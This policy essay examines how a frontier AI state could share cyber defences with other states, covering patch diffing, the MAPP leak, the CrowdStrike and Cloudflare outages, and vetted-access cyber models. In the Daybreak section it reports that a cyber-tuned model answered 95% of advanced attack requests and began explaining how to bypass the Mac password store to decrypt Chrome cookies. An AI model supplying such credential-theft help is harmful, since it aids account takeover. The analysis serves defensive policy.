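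Xiao and colleagues' seven-day figure is optimistic. It comes from Windows Autopatch, a service for managing updates, which typically offers a patch to 90% of enrolled devices in seven days and forces a restart only on day 11. According to Microsoft data from August 2026 reported by OKdiario, fewer than half of the devices at a sample of companies had the patch after two weeks, and about a quarter still lacked it after four. If installation follows an exponential curve that leaves a quarter of devices unpatched after 28 days, each machine is exposed for an average of 19.7 days with immediate delivery and 22.7 with the three-day delay. Slow installation adds far more exposure than the delay does, so a state that installs patches this slowly would gain more from help with installing them than from an earlier copy.

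Organisations often delay installing updates while they test that nothing else breaks, and they now have far more to test. Microsoft fixed 1,093 flaws in November 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), compared with about 100 a month a year earlier. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the October batch was even larger. Microsoft credits AI with finding many of the flaws. As AI finds more flaws, a restraining state receives more patches, but its engineers have more to test and attackers have more to study.

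Attackers are known to use only a small fraction of flaws. By November, the 2026 catalogue had about 95,000 new entries, but the US government had added only 217 flaws that year to its list of flaws that attackers have used. That list can't include flaws used only in attacks nobody noticed, and it reflects a period when exploits were harder to build. It is still a sensible place for a small CERT to start, and a frontier state could make its patches more useful by promptly telling recipients which flaws are under attack.

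### Who hears first

In 2008, Microsoft created a programme that gives security companies details of flaws before the monthly patches come out. The companies can then write detection signatures that block attacks while their customers install the patch. A Microsoft manager told SC Magazine (*Microsoft unveils two programs to help customers patch*) that the aim was to give the companies enough time to write strong signatures while limiting the chance of a leak. Each extra day of notice also gives anyone who obtains the details another day to exploit the flaws before a patch is available.

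The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) came under suspicion in July 2025, when attackers broke into servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within organisations. A researcher had demonstrated the flaws at a hacking contest in May. Red Hot Cyber (2025) reports that Microsoft notified MAPP members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and that the first attacks came on 7 July, one day before the patch. The campaign compromised more than 400 organisations, including the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile. The attacks affected servers that customers ran themselves, not the version Microsoft hosts (Microsoft, *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities*, 2025).

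Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that collects reports of flaws, thought somebody had leaked the details from MAPP, according to SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*. The first attacks came before the patch existed, so those attackers cannot have found the flaws by diffing it. But the timing doesn't prove a leak, because someone else could have found the flaws independently. Microsoft attributed attacks to two Chinese state groups and a third group based in China, but the Chinese government denied involvement.

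Microsoft had already accused a Chinese member of breaching its confidentiality agreement in 2012, and suspected at least two others of leaking flaws in its Exchange email servers in 2021, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). Even so, excluding the Chinese companies would have had a drawback. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) notes that some are long-established firms with large international businesses, although it also cites experts who say Chinese firms are more willing to take part in offensive operations.

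Microsoft kept Chinese firms in the programme but told them less. The limits apply to countries where companies must report flaws to their governments, a spokesman said in Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* (2025) reported that members there would receive a general written description when the patch came out, but no proof-of-concept code. Microsoft says it now gives these members general information six hours before release. New members elsewhere get 24 hours' notice and experienced ones get five days. Microsoft also invites a few trusted partners to test the guidance.

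A restraining state would have difficulty using this scheme. MAPP is for companies that sell security products, so a national CERT could join only a branch for incident responders, which supplies data on files and malicious websites but no comparable early notice. A local security company could qualify for the 24-hour tier, but only if the state did not require it to report flaws to the government, so the state would have to choose between receiving those reports and letting its companies get earlier notice.

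Admitting more states also increases the risk of a leak for existing members. Suppose, for illustration, that each member independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a given flaw. With 100 members, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. With 150 members, it is about 13.9%. The new members get early warning, but the added risk falls on everyone who runs the software, including states that receive no warning. This is a reason to give many recipients short notice and only a few longer notice, roughly as Microsoft does.

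### Ways to shorten the attacker's head start

A frontier state could promise to release each patch to every state at the same time. In the example, this would cut the second state's exposure from 5.5 days per machine to 2.6. A recipient could check whether the frontier state kept its promise by comparing when its copy arrived with when the patch became public. Companies have reasons to stagger installation, such as being able to stop a faulty update before it reaches every machine, so an agreement could require simultaneous delivery but let each state decide how quickly to install the patch.

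Open-source developers could withhold a change to the source code until the update is ready to install. For the Firefox patches that Xiao and colleagues studied, the code change was public for a median of 19 days before the release. Withholding the change would deny attackers that head start, but it would somewhat hinder outsiders who review the code or build their own versions from it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has shortened the wait by moving its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. Neither measure protects machines after the release, when an attacker can compare the finished program before and after the update, as the Windows test showed.

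Brumley and colleagues considered hiding a patch's important change among many irrelevant ones, but noted that it is hard to know how much disguise is enough, and that it may slow the program down. Disguise looks even less promising now. Producing Windows crashes with Mythos Preview cost about $105 per flaw tested, so searching a batch of 1,093 flaws might cost around $115,000 if the others were similar, which a government could easily afford.

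They also proposed encrypted delivery, in which the company sends every machine a patch that nobody can read, waits until most machines have it, and then publishes a short key that unlocks all the copies at once. If nine in ten machines in the example installed the patch immediately and the rest followed the usual curve, exposure would fall from 2.6 days per machine to about 0.26. Offline machines would still miss the key, and everyone would wait longer for the fix, so the method is a poor choice if attackers already know the flaw.

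A more awkward problem is that waterworks and hospitals can't test a patch they can't read, so they would have to install it untested or give up most of the benefit. Whoever holds the key would also control the update. A single key published worldwide would be hard to withhold from one state, but if each state had its own key, the company or its government could withhold one and leave that state with a patch it couldn't open.

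A temporary protective measure can reveal less than the patch. In June 2026, Microsoft fixed a flaw that let attackers disrupt Windows web servers. It also told administrators how to change their settings to protect themselves while they tested the patch (Help Net Security, *Record Microsoft Patch Tuesday, fresh zero-day*, 2026). But the setting limited the size of requests, which is a clue to the flaw. The waterworks would face the same trade-off. A firewall rule against long messages would reveal the flaw almost as clearly as the patch. Blocking all messages from outside would reveal little, but it would also stop engineers from operating the pumps remotely.

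Xiao and colleagues argue that a more durable approach is to make whole classes of flaw harder to exploit, for example by rewriting critical components in programming languages that prevent common memory errors. Attackers would then gain less from a patch, even if they understood it. This could help most with equipment that is slow to get patched, such as industrial controllers and medical devices, but rewriting old software takes much longer than patching it.

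### The exploit as a test of the fix

Defenders can reasonably reply that they need exploits too. Tran and colleagues found that 70.2% of the fixes they studied included no test files, so a recipient often had no ready way to check whether its machines had the flaw or whether the patch removed it. The recipient can use a proof-of-concept exploit to check both. Brumley and colleagues had already suggested that companies could use generated exploits to decide which flaws to fix first.

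The SharePoint attacks show why checking patches matters. Microsoft's first patch did not fully fix the flaw, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Knew of SharePoint Security Flaw But Failed to Effectively Patch It* (2025), which reproduces a Reuters timeline. Organisations that had installed the patch could therefore believe they were safe when they were not. A recipient that could generate many variants of the attack might have found the gap. Running one known exploit is a weaker test, because if the exploit fails, that shows only that the patch blocks that route.

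If a restraining state has no capable model, the frontier state would have to supply the test along with the patch. Microsoft's refusal to give proof-of-concept code to some MAPP members illustrates the objection that such a test could help attackers. This objection is strongest before the patch is public. After release, withholding the code protects less than it used to, since an attacker with access to a strong model may need only minutes or hours to write their own. Without the code, the waterworks' engineers would have to trust a patch they could not test.

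## When one supplier's update fails in many countries at once

A waterworks that can't test a patch relies on the supplier's tests. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that had passed its tests, and about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed without any attack. Airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres in several countries were affected because they had received the same update at the same time. A frontier state that sent patches and detection signatures to ten restraining states could likewise disrupt services in all ten with one faulty update.

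### The twenty-first field

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a computer for signs of attack. The company released new versions of the sensor, including its AI models, in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent customers small data files containing patterns of suspicious behaviour, and the faulty file was one of these. CrowdStrike senior vice president Adam Meyers testified in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025) that the company released ten to twelve such data files a day, each to all customers in one session.

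In February 2024, a new version of the sensor added detection of attacks through named pipes, which are channels that Windows programs use to exchange messages. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition for the new patterns listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed the mismatch for almost five months because the test patterns and the first patterns CrowdStrike released all had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches any value, so the sensor never had to look up the missing one.

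One of the patterns released on 19 July required a specific value in that field. CrowdStrike's checking software passed it because the check was also written for 21 inputs. On customers' machines, the sensor looked for a twenty-first value in a list of 20 and read memory beyond its end. The pump controllers' software has a similar flaw, since it also lacks a check on length.

When an ordinary program makes this mistake, usually only that program crashes. But part of the sensor runs in the Windows kernel. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that kernel code can't fail and restart like a normal application. Security companies accept the risk because a program in the kernel can watch the whole system, start before most malicious software does, and resist an intruder who tries to switch it off.

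CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The withdrawal protected machines that had not yet received the file. Machines that had already crashed still had the file on their disks, and the sensor loads early when Windows starts, so many crashed again before they could download the replacement.

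Some machines eventually stayed up long enough to receive the fix. The Congressional Research Service (2024) wrote that most customers could recover by rebooting, though Stanford University IT's *CrowdStrike Outage Affecting Windows Computers Worldwide* warned that this might take 15 to 20 attempts. Other machines needed a person to start them in a restricted mode and repair them by hand, and Microsoft's *KB5042421* adds that the person might need a recovery key for the encrypted disk. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again a week later. A state with few technicians and many remote pumping stations could expect recovery to take longer.

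Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total. Many of them ran critical services. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion. That included about $860 million for six airlines and $36 million for 130 manufacturers.

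Parametrix sells outage insurance and published its estimate only five days after the crash, so the figure is rough and comes from an interested party. It also leaves out governments, smaller companies and companies based elsewhere, so the worldwide loss may have been larger. Insurance would cover only a small part of the loss. Fortune (2024) reported estimates of insured losses from $300 million to $1.5 billion.

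### The same kind of failure at Cloudflare

Cloudflare operates a network that sits between websites and their visitors and filters out unwanted traffic. One of its filters is a machine-learning model that estimates whether a request comes from a person or an automated program. A file lists the traits of a request that the model uses. Cloudflare's systems rebuild this file every five minutes and send it to the whole network so the filter can keep up with new attacks.

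Cloudflare (2025) reports that a change to database permissions on 18 November 2025 caused duplicate entries in the file listing the traits its model used. The model normally used about 60 traits, and the software had a limit of 200. When the file exceeded that limit, the software that routes traffic stopped working, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. The main outage lasted about three hours, until engineers replaced the file with an older one at 14:30 UTC. The last services recovered at 17:06.

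Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack, because the network kept failing and recovering and the company's separately hosted status page happened to go down too. The network was recovering intermittently because only part of the database was producing bad files. A restraining state whose hospitals lost their protection during a diplomatic dispute might similarly suspect that the supplier had cut it off deliberately.

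Requests still went through on an older version of the routing software, but the system gave them all a score of zero. Customers who used the score to block automated traffic turned away many legitimate visitors. Such a failure can last longer than a crash because the machines appear to be working.

Cloudflare could repair the fault centrally, but most customers couldn't log in to its control panel during the outage, which made it hard for them to change their own settings. CrowdStrike's customers, by contrast, had physical control of their machines but had to repair many of them one at a time.

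Both companies quickly sent a small data file to every machine, and the program that read it could not safely handle a file that differed from what its developers had expected. A frontier state that supplied detection signatures would send frequent updates of this kind.

### Errors, hijacked updates and shared blind spots

The obvious remedy for an accidental error is to install updates in stages. The supplier sends an update to a small group of machines, called a ring, and checks that they keep working before sending it to a larger ring. The CrowdStrike fault would have shown up quickly, since the sensor crashed the next time Windows reported activity on a named pipe. If the first ring had contained 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

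Staging gives much less protection if an attacker has taken over the update channel. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders hid a back door in genuine updates to software that many organisations used to monitor their networks. The machines kept working, so sending the update to a small group first would have raised no alarm. The NotPetya attack of 2017 began with hijacked updates to a Ukrainian accounting program and then destroyed data at companies far outside Ukraine. The US Government Accountability Office saw similar vulnerabilities in the CrowdStrike and SolarWinds incidents, according to MeriTalk's Curran. In both, many organisations trusted one company's program, which gave that company's updates access to their systems.

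A supplier's digital signature on an update doesn't help if an intruder changes the program before the supplier signs it. Two teams could independently build the update from the same source code and compare the results, which would expose a change made during the build. The recipient's CERT could also hold a second key, so that no update installs without its approval. An intruder would then have to deceive or break into two organisations. But the second key would only delay updates unless the CERT had the staff to examine them.

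If ten states use the same detection model, an attacker can obtain a copy or a subscription, alter his program until the model no longer flags it, and then use that program against all ten. Such a blind spot causes no crash or suspicious update, and rolling back to an earlier version won't help if that version has the same blind spot. The remedy is to add a second detector that makes different mistakes.

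A second detector adds more protection when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each of two detectors misses 5% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, 0.25% of attacks get past both. If the second misses half of the attacks that the first misses, 2.5% get past both, ten times as many. Two products built on the same frontier model, or trained on the same examples, might be closer to 2.5%.

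There is still a good argument for sharing a detector. Meyers told the House Committee on Homeland Security that each customer's data helps CrowdStrike protect the others, so an attack stopped at one company improves the defence of all. He was describing his own company's product, but the mechanism is plausible, and a small state would see too few attacks to train a good detector alone. The states could keep this benefit by pooling their data and having two or more suppliers train detectors on it, although detectors trained on the same data would probably miss some of the same attacks.

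### Ten states and a 2% risk

Suppose each of ten states has a 2% chance per year that its cyber defences fail. The expected number of failures is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 a year, whether or not the states share a supplier. But the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 2% if they share a supplier whose failure takes down every customer, compared with 0.02^10, or about 10^−17, if they use ten independent suppliers.

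If the ten states' failures are independent, the probability that at least one state fails rises from 2% to 1 − 0.98^10, about 18.3%. States may still prefer independent failures, since a state that fails alone can borrow engineers and equipment from its neighbours.

Real suppliers are never fully independent. Competing security products run on Windows, which has more than 70% of the desktop market (Jaikaran, *The July 19th Global IT Outages*). Meyers could not think of a security product that works without a kernel driver. Suppliers may also rent computers from the same cloud company, use the same open-source code or buy the same threat data. If they all use one frontier model to write their detection signatures, an error in that model could reach every state even if the states used ten different companies.

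A small shared component is enough to change the result. Suppose all ten suppliers use a component that accounts for 0.2 percentage points of each state's 2% risk, and the rest of the risk is independent.

| | One supplier | Ten independent suppliers | Ten suppliers with a shared component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per year | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one state fails | 2% | 18.3% | 16.8% |
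| Chance that all ten fail together | 2% | about 10^−17 | 0.2% |

Even with a shared component, using ten suppliers makes a joint failure ten times less likely, but the reduction would be far larger if the suppliers failed independently. Adding an eleventh supplier would hardly reduce the risk further, while replacing the shared component in half of the products would reduce it more.

Dan Geer and six other security specialists made the best-known argument against dependence on one supplier in *CyberInsecurity* (2003), a report on Microsoft's dominance of desktop software. They compared that dominance to a monoculture in farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop because every plant has the same weakness. An attack that works on one Windows machine is likely to work on most others, so it can spread widely before anyone responds. They wanted governments to avoid depending on a single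 operating system.

A large supplier can afford better testing than a small one, so its product may fail less often. Suppose ten states either share one large supplier that fails in 0.5% of years or each use a different small supplier that fails in 4% of years. The expected number of state failures is 0.05 a year with the shared supplier and 0.4 with the separate ones. The shared supplier is therefore the better choice unless failing together harms each state more than eight times as much as failing alone. A shared failure probably isn't that much worse when it cuts off email for a few hours, but it might be when it hits hospitals that would otherwise send patients across the border.

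Variety in products limits the spread of a failure when different states use different products, but within a single network it can give an attacker more ways in. If ten states each use a different product, an attacker who breaks one product gets into one state. If a waterworks uses ten products on one connected network, breaking just one of them may be enough to reach the pumps.

### How fast to install, and who decides

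Staging an update delays protection, and attackers can now turn some patches into exploits within hours. But a supplier can catch many faults without waiting days. In the earlier patch example, delaying a state's copy by three hours would raise average exposure from about 2.6 days per machine to 2.7, compared with 5.5 for a three-day delay. A few hours of testing on a first ring of machines would have caught the CrowdStrike fault with little added exposure.

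Delaying an update does more harm when an attack is already under way. A detection signature for a worm that is spreading through hospitals could be much less useful after three hours. The supplier could then use a faster schedule, starting with machines that technicians can easily restore and leaving pump controllers until later.

The order of the rings is also a political question. The restraining states will suspect that they are test subjects if the frontier state always updates its own machines last, but they will go unprotected longest if their own machines always come last. An agreement could instead put perhaps 1% of each state's machines in the first ring, excluding any that control critical equipment. Every state would then bear a similar share of the risks from faulty updates and delayed protection.

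CrowdStrike now lets customers take pattern files early, at general release, later or not at all. Meyers said the company can't override that choice, even in an emergency. He recommended the early option for test machines and acknowledged that customers who wait go without the latest threat information.

A restraining state would need the same right to delay updates, because it knows better than a foreign supplier which of its machines must keep running. The CERT could set the default for the whole country, and a hospital with its own test machines could choose differently. If small utilities had to make every decision themselves, they would probably delay updates for a long time, since many would have nobody to review a dozen a day.

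Rollback has to work on a machine that can't reach the internet. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file in 78 minutes, but a machine that crashes on startup can't download a correction. A better design keeps the last working file on the machine and restores it automatically if the machine crashes soon after an update. The design must also reject versions with known flaws, or an attacker could trigger a rollback and exploit a flaw that a later patch had fixed.

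A second supplier helps most if the state divides its machines between the two. If each supplier has an independent 2% risk of failure, the chance of losing all the machines falls from 2% to 0.04%, but the chance of losing at least half rises to about 4%. The waterworks could use different products on alternate pumps, so that either half could keep some water flowing. It would have to pay for two contracts and train its staff on both products. Running both products on every machine would be a poor substitute, because a kernel fault in either product could still crash every machine.

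### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike corrected the number of fields, added the missing length check and tested every field with specific values. It also began to release pattern files in stages and hired two outside companies to review its code and processes. CrowdStrike says the crash from this file "is now incapable of recurring", but that claim covers only one fault. The staged releases matter more for the future because they limit the damage from faults that nobody has anticipated.

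Microsoft met security companies in September 2024 to discuss safer ways of releasing updates, according to its *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024). It also planned to let security products do more of their work outside the kernel, as Security Boulevard's *After CrowdStrike Crash, Microsoft Mulls New Windows Security Tools* (2024) reports. A crash outside the kernel would usually stop the security product but leave Windows running. CrowdStrike had cautioned in its August 2024 root-cause report that significant work remained before a robust product could do without a kernel driver. Microsoft has since required members of its programme for antivirus companies to commit to testing their incident response, according to CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors*.

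None of this shows how much the risk has fallen. Meyers said CrowdStrike had gone a decade without such an incident before July 2024. A supplier that fails at random, once a decade on average, would have an 82% chance of going two years without a failure even if it changed nothing. Two years without a failure would therefore be weak evidence that the changes work.

Suppliers have also been slow to learn from each other. In 2007, an update from the security company Symantec crashed Windows machines. Representative Eric Swalwell told the hearing that Symantec then introduced gradual releases and automatic rollback and moved code out of the kernel. CrowdStrike was still sending pattern files to everyone at once 17 years later, and Cloudflare's outage came 16 months after CrowdStrike's. A restraining state would do better to write staged releases and offline rollback into its agreement than to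 assume its supplier already has them. It could also ask the supplier to report how many faulty updates the first ring stops, which would provide evidence much sooner than waiting for the next worldwide crash.

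## Hosted cyber models for vetted defenders and foreign governments

With a hosted service, the CERT of a state that forgoes frontier development can choose which software a model examines, including a program that a local contractor wrote for one city's pumps.

An ordinary account may not be enough for this. Developers train their models to refuse requests that could help an attacker, and they add safety classifiers, which are separate models that block dangerous requests and answers. The CERT's engineers need the over-long message that crashes the pump controller to show that it has a flaw, but their request would look dangerous because an attacker would ask for the same thing. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore run vetted-access tiers, where users get fewer refusals once the company has checked their identity and purpose.

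Checking users as well as requests can help a company avoid blocking legitimate work. Suppose one request in a thousand comes from an attacker, and a classifier blocks 90% of attackers' requests and 1% of everyone else's. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks 90 from attackers and 999 from other people, so about 11 in 12 blocked requests are legitimate. Most of those would come from security engineers, because their work looks most like an attack. If the company knows who they are, it can relax the classifier for them and keep it strict for the public.

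Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describe a general version of this idea, which they call differential access, in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025). They set out three approaches. Under Promote Access, a developer makes a low-risk capability widely available. Under Manage Access, it limits a riskier one to users it has approved. Under Deny by Default, it withholds the most dangerous capabilities from almost everyone, but still gives some defenders priority so they can prepare before attackers obtain something similar. Ee and colleagues wrote for developers choosing among customers. A bargain between states also needs a rule for which governments count as defenders, because many governments run hacking operations.

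### From application to first request

OpenAI's earlier scheme, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, had three levels: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and a specialised model called GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) then introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, security skills, planned work and the account they will use. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last criterion could count against a small state, because its CERT may have the least to offer others even if it needs the most help.

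After approval, an administrator still has to turn Daybreak on for particular employees or projects, and in OpenAI's coding app an engineer then has to switch it on before sending a request. Engineers may test only systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test, and they may not share their access with outsiders. The CERT could examine the pump program with the waterworks' permission, but it could not give the waterworks' engineers a login. In a country with hundreds of small utilities, the CERT would become a bottleneck unless the utilities applied separately or bought the service through one of OpenAI's partners.

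| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Any customer | Approved individuals and organisations | Approved organisations |
| Intended work | Reviewing and patching code | Sorting reported flaws, analysing malicious software, responding to incidents, testing patches | Building exploits, testing defences by attacking them, vulnerability research |
| Models with fewer refusals | None | Older models, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Also GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and specialised cyber models |
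| Advanced attack requests answered (August 2026) | 1.5% | 2.0% | 95.0% |

The last row compares GPT-5.6 Sol, with and without Blue, to GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI wrote the test, which used requests such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login, and counted whether the model complied, not whether its answer worked. Sol complied about as often with Blue as without it. OpenAI says Blue removes the system's screening of cyber requests, so most of the remaining refusals presumably come from the model's training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less.

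One of OpenAI's sample requests asked for a tool to get past the password store on a Mac and decrypt Chrome's cookies, which can let a thief use someone's accounts without a password. GPT-5.6-Cyber began to explain how, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused, even with Blue.

A CERT that mainly wants to find and fix flaws may not need Red. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in another internal test, which scored the flaws a model found and the report it wrote. OpenAI thinks this was because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. Blue might therefore be enough for examining the pump program, although the engineers could run into refusals if they asked for a full exploit to test the contractor's fix.

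OpenAI also decides which models each tier covers. GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Blue and refuses fewer requests only under Red. A state with Blue alone could fall behind as stronger models appear, even if no one revoked its access.

Access can also end through no fault of the user. By August 2026, OpenAI had removed some individuals from Blue after finding a fault in its own checks. It apologised and let them reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. At that time, it also allowed no second attempt or appeal after a failed verification. A government could probably negotiate better terms, and would need to do so before building its defences on the service.

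Anthropic began with a strong model that the public could not use. In spring 2026 it launched Claude Mythos Preview through the restricted Project Glasswing programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. It also has a verification programme for security professionals who need fewer blocks on its public models. Glasswing resembles Red in reserving a model for chosen organisations, while the verification programme is closer to Blue.

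The two companies differ more in how they monitor customers. Businesses that want Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5 have had to let the company keep their data for 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI is trying to detect misuse without keeping customers' data.

### Which governments got in, and who chose them

The United States and the United Kingdom were the first countries involved. OpenAI held closed briefings on an earlier specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for American federal agencies, state governments and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). About fifty officials attended an event in Washington, according to UNN's *OpenAI presented a new AI-based cyber tool to the US government*. British departments had used frontier models to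 find more than 400 flaws by mid-June 2026, according to *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026).

In June, access spread to more than 15 countries, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. ENISA did not get OpenAI's models until July, after months of requests, according to Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*. By 10 September it was testing GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5, but not the newest version of Mythos.

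On 23 September, OpenAI announced an agreement to help Ukraine protect civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's CERT handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospitals, energy and telecommunications. The agreement gives Ukraine access to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI oferă Ucrainei un sistem de apărare împotriva atacurilor cibernetice*, which relays a BBC report. ENISA was already trying a newer model when the agreement was announced, so participants in the same programme can receive different models.

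In November, OpenAI named NATO's communications agency, ENISA, Ukraine and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland. NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads or writes) a month. That figure shows heavy use but gives little indication of how much safer NATO's networks became. By the end of the month, OpenAI's help page also had a separate way for governments to apply.

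Every recipient OpenAI named belongs to NATO or the EU, apart from Ukraine. It named no government in Africa, Latin America or Asia, and no adversary of the United States. Non-aligned states with weak defences and no frontier ambitions are the most likely to want the bargain, but none is on the list. The list is probably incomplete, since some recipients may prefer to stay unnamed.

The companies choose their customers, but Washington can overrule them. According to Clubic, the Trump administration initially blocked foreign access to Mythos. Neither the companies nor Washington rewards states for forgoing frontier development, since France has access even though French companies are trying to develop frontier models.

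OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, also starting with American utilities, local governments, small banks and others with few resources. OpenAI said it intended to extend the offer to partner countries in the following weeks. The $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out, and the company wants customers to use it within six months. That may be long enough to examine a country's most important software once, but the credit would not pay for examining every new version afterwards.

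### Flaws found, confirmed and fixed

ENISA's first review with OpenAI's models found four flaws, one of them in Vulnerability-Lookup, a program for tracking security flaws. The program let account-recovery links work more than once, so an attacker could reuse one to reset the password and take over the account. Clubic reports that this flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 and that all four now have fixes.

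ENISA and CERT-EU, the CERT for the EU's institutions, later reviewed 27 software projects with several frontier models. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them, about 84. These figures come from OpenAI's account of the two agencies' November report and cover all the models tested, not only OpenAI's.

The result suggests that the reports reaching maintainers were rarely false alarms. It doesn't measure the models' own accuracy, because people may have discarded weak findings first. If the models had raised 300 possible flaws and the agencies had sent on only the best 88, as few as 28% of the original findings might have been real. The 95% figure also doesn't account for flaws the models missed or show how many of the confirmed flaws were serious.

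On 5 September, Poland's national CERT, CERT Polska, published six flaws in RouterOS, the operating system of MikroTik's network routers. OpenAI says that its models sped up the analysis, and that researchers directed the work and tested each finding on real equipment. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they prevented the attacks it had observed. A hosted service used in one country thus helped produce fixes that protect MikroTik's customers everywhere, including in states with no access to the model. This is the best example so far of how a few well-staffed recipients could help the rest. But six flaws from one project are too few to show how often such work succeeds, and nobody has published how many leads came to nothing.

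The largest counts come only from OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, its open-source work had covered 65 projects and identified 1,885 issues by the start of November. The work had produced 661 patches, and maintainers had accepted 458, or about one for every four issues. This suggests that flaws are being found faster than they are fixed, but it is not a failure rate, because some of the other issues may be duplicates or false alarms and one patch can fix several. In August, OpenAI also said that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system kernel that could give an attacker extra privileges, and that the company was still working with others to disclose and fix them.

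Open-source maintainers are struggling to keep up with security reports. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went from about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Linus Torvalds, who founded Linux, complained in May that the kernel's private security list had become almost unmanageable because different researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. If ten states that forgo frontier development all used one model to search the same popular software, they would make this worse. They could instead divide that software among themselves, and each could spend most of its time on local programs that nobody else will examine.

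Ee and colleagues have since argued that giving defenders access does not by itself create defensive capacity. European evidence supports them. Zorz (2026), in *EU cyber scores look healthy*, reports an ENISA survey in which 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to patch critical systems. As with early patches, finding a flaw sooner helps little if installing the fix takes months.

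OpenAI seems to accept that defenders need more than access to a model. Its pilot with an American centre that shares threat information among local governments combines access with training and hands-on help, including deciding which findings matter and coordinating repairs. A state that forgoes frontier development would need similar support, probably for longer than a pilot. If the frontier state had to choose between paying for more model use and paying for twenty engineers, the engineers might well help more.

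### When the vetted customer is also an attacker

CERT Polska had a good reason to look for flaws in RouterOS, but an intelligence service that wanted to spy through MikroTik routers could have sent the same requests. It would not have had to pretend to own someone else's system, because anyone can buy a router and test it. Until MikroTik released its fixes, the six flaws were as useful to an attacker as to a defender.

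Identity checks work best against criminals and impostors, but they cannot show how a genuine government will use a model's answers. A state's CERT and hacking unit may be in the same ministry, and even if they are separate, the CERT can share its findings with the hacking unit. OpenAI's approved customers already include defence and law enforcement organisations. OpenAI also supported NATO's Crossed Swords exercise in 2026, in which participants built and deployed AI agents, models that carry out a series of actions on a computer by themselves, for cyber operations. Participants could use skills from such an exercise for attack as well as defence.

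The clearest sign that a user is a defender and not an attacker is that they report the flaws they find with the model to the software's maker instead of keeping them secret. An agreement could therefore require the recipient to report every confirmed flaw in widely used software within, say, 30 days. If the provider kept a record of confirmed findings, inspectors could compare it with the reports that makers received. This would not catch a state that copied a finding and used it during those 30 days, and the provider would have to keep information that the recipient might want deleted.

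A frontier state could also limit the recipient to certain targets. It might approve access for the pump program and a list of other national systems, but refuse general research on products such as routers. That would reduce offensive spillover, but it would have prevented CERT Polska's work, which helped far more people than a review of Polish systems alone would have.

The service may only speed up the work of a government that already has skilled hackers, but it may give a government without them a new capability. The provider therefore faces an awkward choice, because the states with the weakest teams have the most to gain from the service, whether they use it for defense or attack.

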